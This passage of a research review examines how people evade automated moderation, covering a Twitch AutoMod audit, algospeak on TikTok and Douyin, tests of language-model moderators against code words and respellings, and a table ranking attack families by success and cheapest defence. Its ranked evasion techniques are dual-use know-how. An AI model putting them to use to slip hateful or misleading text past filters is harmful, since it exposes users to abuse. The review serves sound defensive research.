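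| ToxiGen | Implicitly hateful and harmless statements generated by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets with implied hate, and harmless ones | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod had its highest recall on DynaHate, but its decisions there were no better than guessing because it flagged harmless texts as often as hateful ones. Nearly three quarters of the harmless texts it flagged contained profanity, according to a language model that checked them.

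The overall recall of 22% depends on the mix of datasets and on their labels, which other researchers assigned without Twitch's rules in mind. The test also excluded AutoMod's separate filters for hostility, profanity and sexual content, which might have caught some of the missed texts. The strictness setting made little difference to recall. On the implicit tweets, recall was 5.3% at the lowest active setting and 6.4% at the highest.

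Shukla and colleagues also gave seven language models Twitch's guidelines and tested them on 10,000 of the texts, half of them hateful. The models caught 72% to 86% of the hateful texts, while AutoMod caught 24%. But the model with the highest recall had an F1 of 0.78, so it must have flagged roughly a third of the harmless texts, compared with about a sixth for AutoMod. A live chat that held a third of harmless messages would be barely usable, so AutoMod's recall may be low partly because it has to let ordinary conversation through.

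### How much depended on slurs

To test whether AutoMod relied on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts without slurs that it had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110. Because nothing else had changed, this is much stronger evidence of reliance on slurs than the observation that most of the missed texts contained no swear words.

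The researchers also tested whether AutoMod blocks acceptable messages. They chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o use them in supportive or educational sentences, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, including "All LGBTQ people should live freely". Together, the two tests show that AutoMod, much like Perspective in 2017, reacted strongly to certain words and very little to what people meant by them.

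Surrounding messages didn't affect what AutoMod blocked either. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts when the bot sent them alone, and the same 35 when the bot mixed them with 100 harmless ones. Changing the order had no effect. Because the posts were unrelated, the experiment didn't test splitting a word across messages, though AutoMod would presumably miss that too.

### A user who knows about the filter

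The last experiment simulated a user who knows that AutoMod looks for certain words and so disguises them. Shukla and colleagues took 50 sensitive words and phrases and used GPT-4o to write seven sentences for each, one with the normal spelling and six with different disguises.

| Change | Share of sentences AutoMod caught |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Respelled by sound | 42% |
| Spaces added | 22% |
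| Punctuation added | 20% |
| Two methods combined | 14% |
| Some letters replaced with asterisks or symbols | 4% |
| Letters reversed | 0% |

Each row covers only 50 sentences, so these figures are rough. The true rate for words respelled by sound could be anywhere from 28% to 57%, but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance.

AutoMod was much better at catching variants of a few of the worst terms. It caught one notorious racial slur in every form except the reversed one. Twitch may have listed variants of that word or trained on many examples of it. Either approach is feasible for a handful of slurs but much harder for every insult in the language.

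The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of evasion. GPT-4o was told to write meaningful sentences but was not told to make them hateful, so some may have been harmless, and AutoMod would have been right to pass those. Also, no readers checked whether the disguised words were still understandable. Most people can fill in a few asterisks, but few would decode a reversed word at the speed of a live chat.

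The simulated user was also less persistent than the Roblox players, trying each disguise only once and never learning from a block. Even so, the disguises other than reversal got past AutoMod in 58% to 96% of cases. A single respelled insult would have got past Perspective about one time in four, according to a rough estimate from ANTHRO's random spellings. AutoMod therefore seems to have been easier to evade, although the two tests used different words and altered them differently.

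Shukla and colleagues contacted Twitch before publishing. Their results describe AutoMod in the winter of 2024–25, and Twitch could have changed it since then to catch the disguises they tried.

### Real users or known messages

In the Twitch sandbox, the researchers could see the text of every blocked message, which they couldn't do with the Roblox recordings. This let them calculate recall and false positive rates, and test whether changing one word changed the decision. But Twitch's users didn't write those messages to get past AutoMod. The 22% figure comes from four datasets, and AutoMod could catch a larger or smaller share of hate speech in real chats.

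The gap matters most when deciding which evasion to defend against first. Asterisks were the most effective readable disguise on Twitch, but the audit does not show how often Twitch users type them. Message splitting was the most frequent technique among the 94 Roblox users, but nobody has measured how often it succeeds there.

Researchers could combine the methods by collecting retries from real chats and replaying them, in order, in a sandbox. They would need the blocked attempts as well as the successful ones, so screen recordings wouldn't be enough. Few platforms are suitable for the sandbox. Of the 43 large platforms Shukla and colleagues examined, only Twitch and Reddit offered both a closed space for testing and advanced moderation tools.

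The platforms are in a better position, since they can see what they block. Roblox already collects retries for training. If its staff sorted a random sample of these retries by technique and recorded which ones got through, they could estimate how common each technique is and how often it works. Roblox's announcements about its filters don't include such figures.

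## Algospeak: code words and respellings that people can still read

When a video disappears without a clear reason or reaches fewer viewers than usual, the person who posted it often has to guess which word was to blame, unlike a Roblox player whose message is blocked. Much algospeak comes from these guesses. The best-known English examples are "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "seggs" for "sex".

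Many people who write algospeak haven't broken a rule, but alter a word because they suspect that a filter will misclassify it. Most experiments on evasion instead start with text that breaks a rule and then disguise it.

### What TikTok creators try to avoid

Nineteen TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada explained in interviews in June and July 2022 why they altered words. Some taught sex education or talked about sexual assault, race or LGBTQ+ life. Others told jokes or promoted a business. Most had learned what to avoid by trial and error or by watching other creators, and they believed that TikTok searches captions, hashtags and on-screen text for particular words.

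One creator of educational videos about sexual assault had a video removed for harassment after writing the word "harassment" in it. Such videos stayed up when the word was partly disguised. A sex educator had an anatomical diagram removed. Several creators thought that TikTok had started detecting popular respellings, and that invented words like "unalive" went undetected for longer than spellings with digits. When altered text stopped working, some switched to emoji or gestures, or whispered the word.

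These interviews can't show how common algospeak is, because the interviewers found the creators by searching TikTok for it. The creators were also guessing at why TikTok removed their videos. TikTok might have removed a video about assault because a hostile viewer reported it, in which case disguising a word in the next video made no difference.

People also use algospeak to hide their meaning from other users. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives "le$bean" for "lesbian" as a typical disguise, and adds that some people use such spellings so that only certain other users will understand them. Those people would presumably keep doing so if TikTok turned off its filter.

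### Altered captions in 200,000 videos

The best measurement of how often people alter words comes from Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells the plot of a film. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, extracted the captions from 200,913 of these videos on 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they have far more followers. The narrators say the ordinary word aloud while the caption shows an altered one, so the original is easy to check.

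Zhao counted only one kind of alteration, in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters, as when the second character of the word for "elf" becomes an L. Zhao used a version of GPT-4o to suggest altered terms and checked every one, which produced a list of 2,067. The count leaves out emoji, split words and code words such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so the true rates must be higher.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Zhao's figures for all topics add up to 89,765 altered occurrences out of about 3.3 million occurrences of the listed words, or 2.7%. The list contains only words that somebody had altered at least once, and even for these, a filter would process about 36 ordinary spellings for every altered one.

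The table shows the share of occurrences that creators altered in selected topics. The last two columns compare videos with a paid advertisement to videos without one that the same channels posted on the same day.

| Topic | All videos | With an advertisement | Same day, no advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4.3% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Weapons | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
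| Police | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Blood | 2.4% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Superlatives ("most", "first") | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Creators disguise superlatives as well as words about killing and drugs. Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms have punished sellers for making them. Creators seem to have extended the rule to film plots, even though calling somebody the first victim is not an advertising claim.

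To test whether creators were right about which words cause trouble, Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check their text before posting. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample. They also produced about 4,000 flags, mostly on words that creators had left alone. Douyin disputes many of the supposed rules. One of its vice presidents said that the restrictions apply only to people selling goods, and called it a rumour that creators must write "rice" for "money".

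None of this shows what Douyin's filter does, since the toolmakers profit when creators are cautious and Douyin has its reputation to protect. But creators, toolmakers and the platform clearly disagree about where the limits are. Zhao concludes that creators act on their beliefs about moderation and don't trust the platform's assurances enough to stop.

After controlling for channel and caption length, Zhao found that the alteration rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in videos with an advertisement, and 3.1 points lower for the 189 most frequently altered words. Zhao had expected creators with advertisers to alter more words, because they have more to lose. The number of followers made no measurable difference to the rate.

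Zhao suggests that creators with advertisers take more care over blood and superlatives, where they have had explicit warnings, and less over everything else. The evidence that they take more care is the weaker part. Only 498 videos had an advertisement. If those videos contained as many listed words as the average video, the figure for blood is based on about 350 occurrences, and the difference between 2.9% and 3.4% is about two altered words. Why creators would take less care over drugs and the police remains unexplained.

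Hardly any of the 2,067 terms are political. Zhao suspects that creators avoid political subjects entirely because the penalties are too severe, and a study of altered words can't measure that avoidance.

### Earlier codes on Instagram and Twitter

People were respelling words to get around moderation well before TikTok. After Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promote eating disorders, users moved to respelled versions. Chancellor and colleagues studied this change in 2016. According to Georgia Tech's summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), they found that posts under the respelled hashtags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

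The headline's claim that the ban made things worse is hard to establish from that comparison, because the people who were most unwell may also have been the most determined to keep posting. Either way, the ban had moved some of the most worrying posts where a search for the ordinary word wouldn't find them. Chancellor suggested leaving the hashtags searchable and showing links to sources of help to anyone who selects one.

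In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) tracked spelling in the same community across more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive spelling helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Members might therefore keep an altered spelling long after it has stopped evading moderation.

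In the autumn of 2016, a hateful code spread on Twitter in which users replaced the names of ethnic and religious groups with the names of internet companies and other harmless words, all spelled normally. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) describes this as an attempt to escape suspension and defeat automatic systems like Google's Conversation AI, the project that produced Perspective. Perspective hadn't launched yet, so these users were partly adapting to a filter they had only heard about.

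Magu and colleagues collected more than a million tweets containing the code words over about a month. Blocking the words wouldn't work, because one of them was "Skype", which most people use when talking about video calls. Instead, they labelled 1,999 tweets and trained a simple classifier on which other words appeared in each one. Nearby political hashtags and violent verbs were much more informative than the company names.

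The classifier caught 873 of 1,048 hateful tweets, a recall of 83%. It also flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25%. That rate is too high for practical use. If one in 100 tweets containing these words were hateful, only about one flag in 30 would be correct.

Some of the harmless tweets used the code in its hateful sense. In one, somebody told a racist user that everyone knew what the words meant and that the account wouldn't last. Magu and colleagues labelled it harmless because its writer was defending the targeted groups. A classifier that learned only the code's meanings would flag it along with the abuse.

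Somebody also has to notice a code before labelling examples of it. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (Taylor, 2017) aims to find new code words automatically. Its method first locates extremist communities, then learns from their posts which ordinary words they use in an unusual sense. This depends on finding the community that uses a code, so it would work badly for a code that a few friends share.

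### When odd wording breaks no rule

If a platform treated all algospeak as suspicious in itself, it would punish sex educators and people who talk about assault, many of whom started disguising words after a platform removed a video they thought was harmless. That approach could make sense for a small set of disguised slurs.

People also use code words for ordinary purposes, such as reviewing restaurants. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studies Google Maps reviews in which Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints from restaurant owners. "Newspaper eat" is a literal translation of two Chinese characters that sound like "not tasty" when said quickly. Chinese readers can work out the meaning, but an owner who relies on machine translation sees nonsense. The customers want to avoid an argument or retaliation, and few platforms would consider the complaint itself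 a violation.

Coded reviews were also rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. They then searched a much larger collection and gathered 900. The most frequent coded spelling, with 102 uses, replaces a common grammatical particle with a similar-sounding character, which gives the sentence a cute tone but hides nothing.

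The most useful recent collection for English is in *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators read 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts written between October 2025 and May 2026 and marked every expression with a hidden meaning. They found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. This figure doesn't measure how common such expressions are, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with likely terms.

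Of the roughly 900 coded posts, 331 contained respellings by sound, 240 contained abbreviations, 151 contained altered letters or symbols, and 128 contained existing words or phrases with a new meaning. These numbers suggest that people use several methods, though the search terms will have influenced the counts. About one coded expression in seven combined at least two methods.

Firoozfar and colleagues then asked current language models to find the coded posts. With a prompt that described 11 ways of hiding meaning, GPT-5.4 caught 94% of the posts with altered letters or symbols and 71% of those with reassigned words. Without that description, it caught 80% and 56%. The longer prompt also made the model flag more expressions that weren't coded.

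A hit in this test means only that the model detected a hidden meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues stress that the way someone hides a meaning doesn't show whether it is harmful, and they advise against removing posts on this basis. They suggest using such a detector first, then having another model or a person assess the target, intent and context. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves moderation decisions.

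### Understood by people, missed by the filter

Every disguise risks losing some of the audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this risk into a formula. Their attacker wants as many people as possible to understand a message that breaks a rule, and wants the filter to miss it. Let d stand for the amount of alteration, here the number of altered words, and U(d) for the share of readers who still understand the message. Fillies and colleagues assume that U falls along a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts high, drops and levels off near zero:

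U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

When d equals β, the exponent is zero and U is exactly one half. So β is the number of altered words at which half the readers lose the meaning, and α controls how suddenly they lose it. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher β. The chance D(d) that the detector flags the message should fall along a similar curve. The attacker's best choice is the d that gives the highest value of

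U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Suppose that when four words are altered, 60% of readers understand the message and the filter flags it 30% of the time. The expected share of readers who both receive and understand the message is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Altering a fifth word lowers understanding to 40% and detection to 10%, which reduces that share to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the attacker should stop at four.

Treating the product as the share of readers who receive and understand the message assumes that the versions that get past the filter are as readable as the ones it catches. The most garbled versions probably get through most easily, in which case the product overstates the attacker's success.

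To estimate the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. One was that masks deprive the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o identified the six words in each statement that most influenced its classification. A researcher then made five versions of each statement, altering from one to five of those words, starting with the most influential. Repeating this with seven strategies produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 items. Seven language models classified each item as misinformation or not and, in a separate task, tried to restore the altered words.

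The table gives the 50% points for GPT-4o-mini, the model that Fillies and colleagues analyse in most detail.

| Strategy | Altered words before half the statements pass | Altered words before the model fails to restore half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as another known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrasing (single words) | 4.4 | 0.8 |
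| Respelling by sound | 5.2 | Not reached |
| Respelling as an unknown word | Not reached | Not reached |

An attacker wants the first number to be low and the second to be high. Code words have the lowest first number, and with four of them 80% of the statements passed. But with just one code word, GPT-4o-mini could restore the original only 40% of the time. The fitted curve has only about 7% of statements passing with one code word, so the product of the two rates is roughly 0.4 × 0.07, or 3%. With three code words, about 60% pass, but the model can restore almost none of them. By this measure, code words are close to useless for an audience that hasn't learned the code.

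Simple respellings had the opposite problem, because GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements when five words were respelled into strings that aren't words, for instance by putting digits in place of letters. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to models having seen old conventions, such as "3" for "e", many times. Respelling by sound worked somewhat better, but fewer than half the statements went unflagged even with five altered words.

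Of the strategies in the table, only respelling a word as another known word clearly gets half the statements through before half the meanings are lost. At five altered words, the fitted curves give about 75% of statements passing and 46% of meanings restored, for a product of 35%. This product is rough because the curve for restored meanings fits the data only moderately well. Altering five words also means changing a third to a half of the words in a short sentence, which few people would bother to do by hand.

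### How much weight the thresholds can bear

The main weakness is that language models stood in for human readers. Members of a forum know its code words and would have a much higher β than GPT-4o-mini, while a stranger scrolling quickly might have a lower one. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that they need experiments with people. The models also had to recover the original words with at least 95% similarity, which is a stricter test than understanding, because someone who reads "air" in place of "oxygen" understands the message without knowing that a word has changed.

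That probably explains the odd result for paraphrasing, where replacing one word was enough to defeat the model more than half the time. Fillies and colleagues use "paraphrasing" to mean replacing words one at a time, which is closer to synonym substitution than to the rewritten messages in HateBench. Their 4.4 figure for paraphrasing therefore doesn't show how well a full paraphrase evades detection.

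Some of the statements that passed may not have been evasions. If the code words leave a sentence meaningless to everyone, a model that finds no misinformation in it is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast let half the statements through at about 1.7 code words, fewer than it took for any other model. The experiment can't show whether these two models were easier to fool or less likely to guess what a nonsensical sentence was supposed to mean. Like NoisyHate, it included no harmless texts, so it couldn't reveal false positives.

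The evidence is limited to 20 sentences, all written by researchers, on one heavily discussed topic. A model trained on many repetitions of the claim about masks may recognise it from the unaltered words. The isolated sentences also lacked the clues that real conversations supply. Kaushik and Hasan describe a Roblox player who replaced a swear word in a phrase so familiar that anybody could work out the original.

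The numbers need some caution. For GPT-4o-mini and code words, the detection threshold is 2.71 in the detailed results but 3.70 in the comparison of all seven models. The lower figure fits better with the report that 80% of statements passed at four code words. In the same comparison, two unrelated models have identical thresholds for restoring meaning, to four decimal places, on five of the seven strategies. Coarse data or a copying error could explain the match.

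The ranking of strategies is more believable than the thresholds because other evidence supports it. GPT-5.4 missed 29% of the real posts with reassigned words but only 6% of those with altered letters or symbols. The TikTok creators had reached the same view from experience when they chose "unalive" over a spelling with digits.

Fillies and colleagues see an advantage for platforms when moderation pushes users from loose rewording towards a fixed code, because users then have to invent the code and teach it to their readers, and newcomers can't follow it. In the restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues studied, 111 of the 184 different coded expressions appeared only once, and some were so obscure that the annotators struggled with them. The funny, memorable ones spread, which makes their meaning less hidden.

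People can learn a code quickly, though. Magu and colleagues date the first reported use of the Twitter code to 23 September 2016. Its use peaked around 4 October, 11 days later, and by then its opponents could read it too.

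## How the threat models compare

The table compares the families of attack by how much time and effort they take, how well they work, and who uses them. For example, the 2016 Twitter code took days to spread among its users, while anyone can misspell an insult in a second. The table includes the six families from the referee example and adds a seventh, in which an attacker puts harmless words around an unchanged message to dilute its score. "No data" marks a gap in the published evidence.

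| Family | Knowledge and feedback needed | Cost to the attacker | Readability | Evidence of real use | Effect on older classifiers | Effect on language models and newer services | Cheapest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible misspellings | None, though seeing a block helps | Seconds | High if only the insult changes | Strong: news comments, Reddit, Roblox | About 1 in 4 passed Perspective (rough estimate); 58–96% passed Twitch's AutoMod | 67–71% success against omni-moderation; GPT-5.4 overlooked 6% | Spelling repair, training on real misspellings |
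| Look-alike and invisible characters | None | Seconds with a conversion tool | Nearly perfect | Strong in spam; present in abuse, motive unclear | Average recall of 32%, against 74% with the letters restored | No data on moderation in English; GPT-4o-mini can restore most letters | Character table, removal of invisible characters |
| Synonym substitution | Scores, or a private copy of the classifier | About 40–330 queries for a short text | Mostly readable, but the meaning often shifts | None found | 67–97% success on toxic texts, not all of it valid | 82.5% against omni-moderation with group names kept | Hiding the scores |
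| Paraphrase by a language model | Pass or block | About 16 queries and a free model | Fluent, but often no longer a violation | Likely in spam; none documented in abuse | 80–94% success, about 29–42% valid | About 92% against omni-moderation; 7 of 10 checked were still as hateful | Limits on retries |
| Code words | An audience that knows the code | Nothing to type, but slow to teach | High for insiders, low for others | Strong, though much of it breaks no rule | No data before retraining | GPT-5.4 overlooked 29% | Adding known codes to the policy or training data |
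| Message splitting | Pass or block, shown at once | Seconds | No data, but probably high in a quiet chat | Most frequent among 94 often-blocked Roblox users | No data | No separate data | Giving the classifier several lines at once |
| Added harmless words | None | Seconds | Message unchanged | Common in spam, as hidden text | One model's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.15 | One phishing email misled GPT-4o mini | Removing hidden text, scoring sentences separately |

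These figures come from different texts and classifiers, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The omni-moderation results are from Becker and colleagues, whose attacks had access to the model's scores. The GPT-5.4 figures count posts in which the model detected no hidden meaning, whether or not the post broke a rule.

Researchers have often measured the success rate of synonym substitution, even though there are no documented cases of people using it to evade moderation. They have not measured the success rate of message splitting, which people do use. This is probably because synonym substitution is easier to test. A program can swap synonyms in any public dataset, but a test of message splitting needs whole conversations, including the blocked lines.

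Query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. TextFooler's average of 329 queries would take five and a half minutes on Perspective's free quota of one request a second, but would require 329 posts on a platform's own filter. Attackers can also use skill in place of queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning pair needed 320 queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while a lone contestant needed 608 and finished on day 12. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but the query counts still don't show who worked hardest.

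### Attackers as they are

Many researchers think their field studies the wrong attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looks mainly at defences for image classifiers. The attacker in that work usually receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. But someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of making slight changes to its image. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and to name at least one real situation that fits.

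Threat models also differ in whether the attacker has to start from a given example. TextFooler does, because it has to disguise the sentence it receives. A spammer only needs to get some advertisement through, and the attacker Gilmer and colleagues call a "content troll" only needs to get something objectionable onto a site. Both can drop a sentence that the filter catches and write another. That freedom helps attackers a lot. Crowdworkers fooled a film-review classifier far more often when they could write anything.

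Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice by examining web pages for which a security company's phishing detector had given uncertain results in July 2022. They reviewed about 4,600 of the 9,174 pages until they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, altered company names and misspelled words, as in "Passwrd". Little about the pages suggested that the phishers had computed gradients, which most white-box attacks use.

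The sample would miss a well-optimised attack, because it excludes pages that the detector was confident were safe. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they said they couldn't yet prove the claim in its title. For moderation, though, the Roblox recordings support the claim, since players there tried a handful of variants by hand.

Critics continue to object to unrealistic threat models. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue that researchers often study a model alone, while companies use it as part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks in network security use a lot of resources and achieve little. It argues that the practical threat there comes from simple changes made without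 any knowledge of the model.

### Finding the weakness first

Defenders of worst-case tests reply that developers should find a weakness before attackers do. Today's attackers may be unsophisticated, but nobody can rule out better ones later, and a filter isn't very secure if it works only while people don't understand it. Attackers also may not need the researchers' tools. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that somebody without gradients could make random changes and keep the best one. Gradients would then only speed up the search.

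*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy et al., 2026) provides the strongest recent support for worst-case testing. It found that text most readers recognise as harmful can go almost undetected by thirteen moderation systems.

Perspective's history also gives this side some support, because by 2018 the system caught most of the misspellings published in 2017. But researchers don't always find attacks first, as spammers' early use of invisible characters shows.

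A "worst case" also covers only the changes an attack allows. TextFooler never puts a dot inside a word, so a classifier that withstands it may still miss "id.iot". The sound-based network built to resist ANTHRO was similarly vulnerable to mechanical typos.

Fixing a weakness also takes staff away from other work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already get through. His question is fair for a synonym attack that needs hundreds of scored queries, but it applies much less to a weakness that any user could exploit after reading one post about it.

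### Must the disguise go unnoticed?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice the changes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject this requirement for moderation because someone sending an offensive message wants it to pass the filter and still offend, however badly spelled it looks. They would rank attacks by success, preserved meaning and number of queries, and treat keeping changes small and grammar correct as secondary.

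One study tested six crude rules for altering text, such as adding a space inside a word, swapping two letters or adding harmless words at the end. The attacker saw only whether a text passed. On hateful and offensive tweets, the rules succeeded 72% of the time with about 19 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10% of the time with 78. DeepWordBug, an older misspelling attack, reached 85% at its stronger setting, so the advantage seems to come from misspelling words rather than from these particular rules.

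On spam emails, none of the attacks succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. Emails are long, and a few altered words rarely change the decision.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) argue in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that fake reviews and phishing emails have to look normal because their readers are on guard. They also treat suspicion as a matter of degree. A reader may take "gaced" for a typo in "graced", but "usa childish comedies" in place of "american teen comedies" looks machine-generated. Dyrmishi and colleagues take the same side, counting an attack as a failure if its text looked machine-generated.

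Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. How much an attacker needs to hide the changes depends on the reader's relationship to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirated boxing match, whose viewers tolerate odd cropping because they want the stream to stay online. Followers who decode "unalive" cooperate in the same way. The target of an insult doesn't cooperate, but only has to understand it. A fraud victim has to believe the message, and of these readers only the victim gives the attacker a strong reason to hide the changes. Even then, the disguise can be imperfect: Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real attack that required undetectable changes and found no compelling example.

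### Five tries at one in ten

Suppose a filter stops 90% of the disguised versions of an insult. Each version then passes with probability p = 0.1. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter has 90% recall and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of getting past it at least once. The chance rises to 65% with ten attempts and 90% with 22. A test that submits each text only once will measure the 90% recall but not how often users get through by retrying.

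Real attempts aren't independent, partly because a filter may know some insults much better than others. Suppose it passes only 2% of variants for four fifths of insults, but 42% for the remaining fifth. The average is still 10%, but the chance of success in five attempts falls to

0.8 × (1 − 0.98⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.58⁵) = 0.26

because most users have picked an insult that the filter knows well, and they keep failing with it.

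People can also learn from a block and change their method, like the Roblox player who switched from using an app's initials to describing its name. If each block raises the chance of success by five percentage points, from 10% on the first attempt to 30% on the fifth, 68% of users succeed within five attempts. The 41% figure can therefore be too high or too low.

A rate limit restricts how often a user can try. Reducing five independent attempts to three lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 41% to 27%, but only until the limit resets. By then an angry fan may have calmed down or the match may be over, whereas a spammer's software can wait for the reset and try again.

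Account penalties have a more lasting effect. If each blocked attempt leads to suspension with probability s = 0.2, the chance of ever getting through on one account is

p / (p + (1 − p)s) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36

however patient the user is. Within five attempts it is 29%. Penalties hurt query-hungry attacks most. If a paraphrase attack succeeds only on its sixteenth attempt, the account has to survive 15 blocks first, and the chance of that is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%.

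Attackers can buy more accounts to get around rate limits, but the limits still help because they make attempts cost money. In this example, nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds, so a spammer loses an average of 1.8 accounts per delivered message. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Gmail's experience, calls rate limits a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

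Bursztein also advises platforms to give attackers little feedback and to delay it. Facebook combines several such measures, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta. It blocks rapid automated attempts, can set lower rate limits for suspicious accounts, and typically doesn't reveal which layer of its defences caught a post. It may also respond differently to the same post at different times, which makes trial and error less informative. The drawback is that honest users, like many of the TikTok creators, can't tell what happened either.

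### Four kinds of attacker

A harasser in a chat wants one person to read an insult immediately. Misspellings, split messages and improvised sly remarks suit this because they take seconds to write and the target can understand them without help. A code word works only if the target knows it. Text classifiers matter most against harassers, because other defences can miss them. Facebook's outer defences check for automation, fake accounts and abnormal activity, but a genuine user who loses their temper may show none of these. Suspension can deter harassers who value their accounts, but not those who have just created one.

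A creator trying to avoid demotion needs to protect their account, so repeated trial and error is unattractive. It would also teach them little, because demotion fits well with what Apruzzese and colleagues call "invisible" systems, whose users may not know whether anything happened, when or why. Code words and familiar respellings suit creators best because their audience wants to understand them, and they can repeat the same one in every video until viewers know it.

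Spammers want a large share of their messages to arrive, so losing any one matters little. Look-alike characters, hidden harmless text and machine paraphrases suit them because the recipient sees a normal message. One spammer noticed that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last. According to Bursztein, the spammer then filled an invisible first copy with the names of reputable websites to mislead the filter, a trick that a list of misspellings would not have helped to stop.

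An organised campaign can divide the attempts among its members. If 22 members each try one variant, the independent model gives a 90% chance that at least one gets through, and no member has more than one message blocked. The rest can then copy the version that worked. Members can also learn a shared code, as the Twitter users did in 2016.

Attackers who work together leave traces outside the text. *Deep Entity Classification* describes a system that judges an account partly by the properties and behaviour of the accounts connected to it, which are hard to fake in large numbers. The system would be less useful against volunteers who use their own long-established accounts.

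Groups can also attack the way a filter learns. Bursztein recounts that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's classifier by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. None of the families in the table covers this kind of attack, because the spammers didn't need to change the text of their messages.

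## How benchmarks should test for evasion

A benchmark is a shared set of labelled texts that researchers use to compare classifiers. Its designers must decide which disguises to include to test for evasion and how much each should count. Existing benchmarks differ so much in these choices that a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

### Tests for one weakness at a time

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short English texts divided into 29 tests, each for one kind of wording. To choose the tests, the researchers read earlier studies and interviewed 21 people who work on online hate at 16 organisations. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Five annotators labelled every text, and the researchers dropped those on which fewer than four agreed.

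Five of the tests, with 760 texts in total, cover altered spelling. In December 2020, Perspective caught 89% of the hateful texts with swapped letters, 80% of those with missing spaces, 74% of those with missing letters, 74% of those with spaces inside words and 68% of those with digits for letters. Overall, it caught 76% of the hateful texts with altered spelling and 95% of the other hateful texts. A developer can tell from these separate results what to repair first, but couldn't from a single accuracy figure.

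As Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. All 760 misspelled texts are hateful, so a classifier could score 100% on them by flagging every odd spelling.

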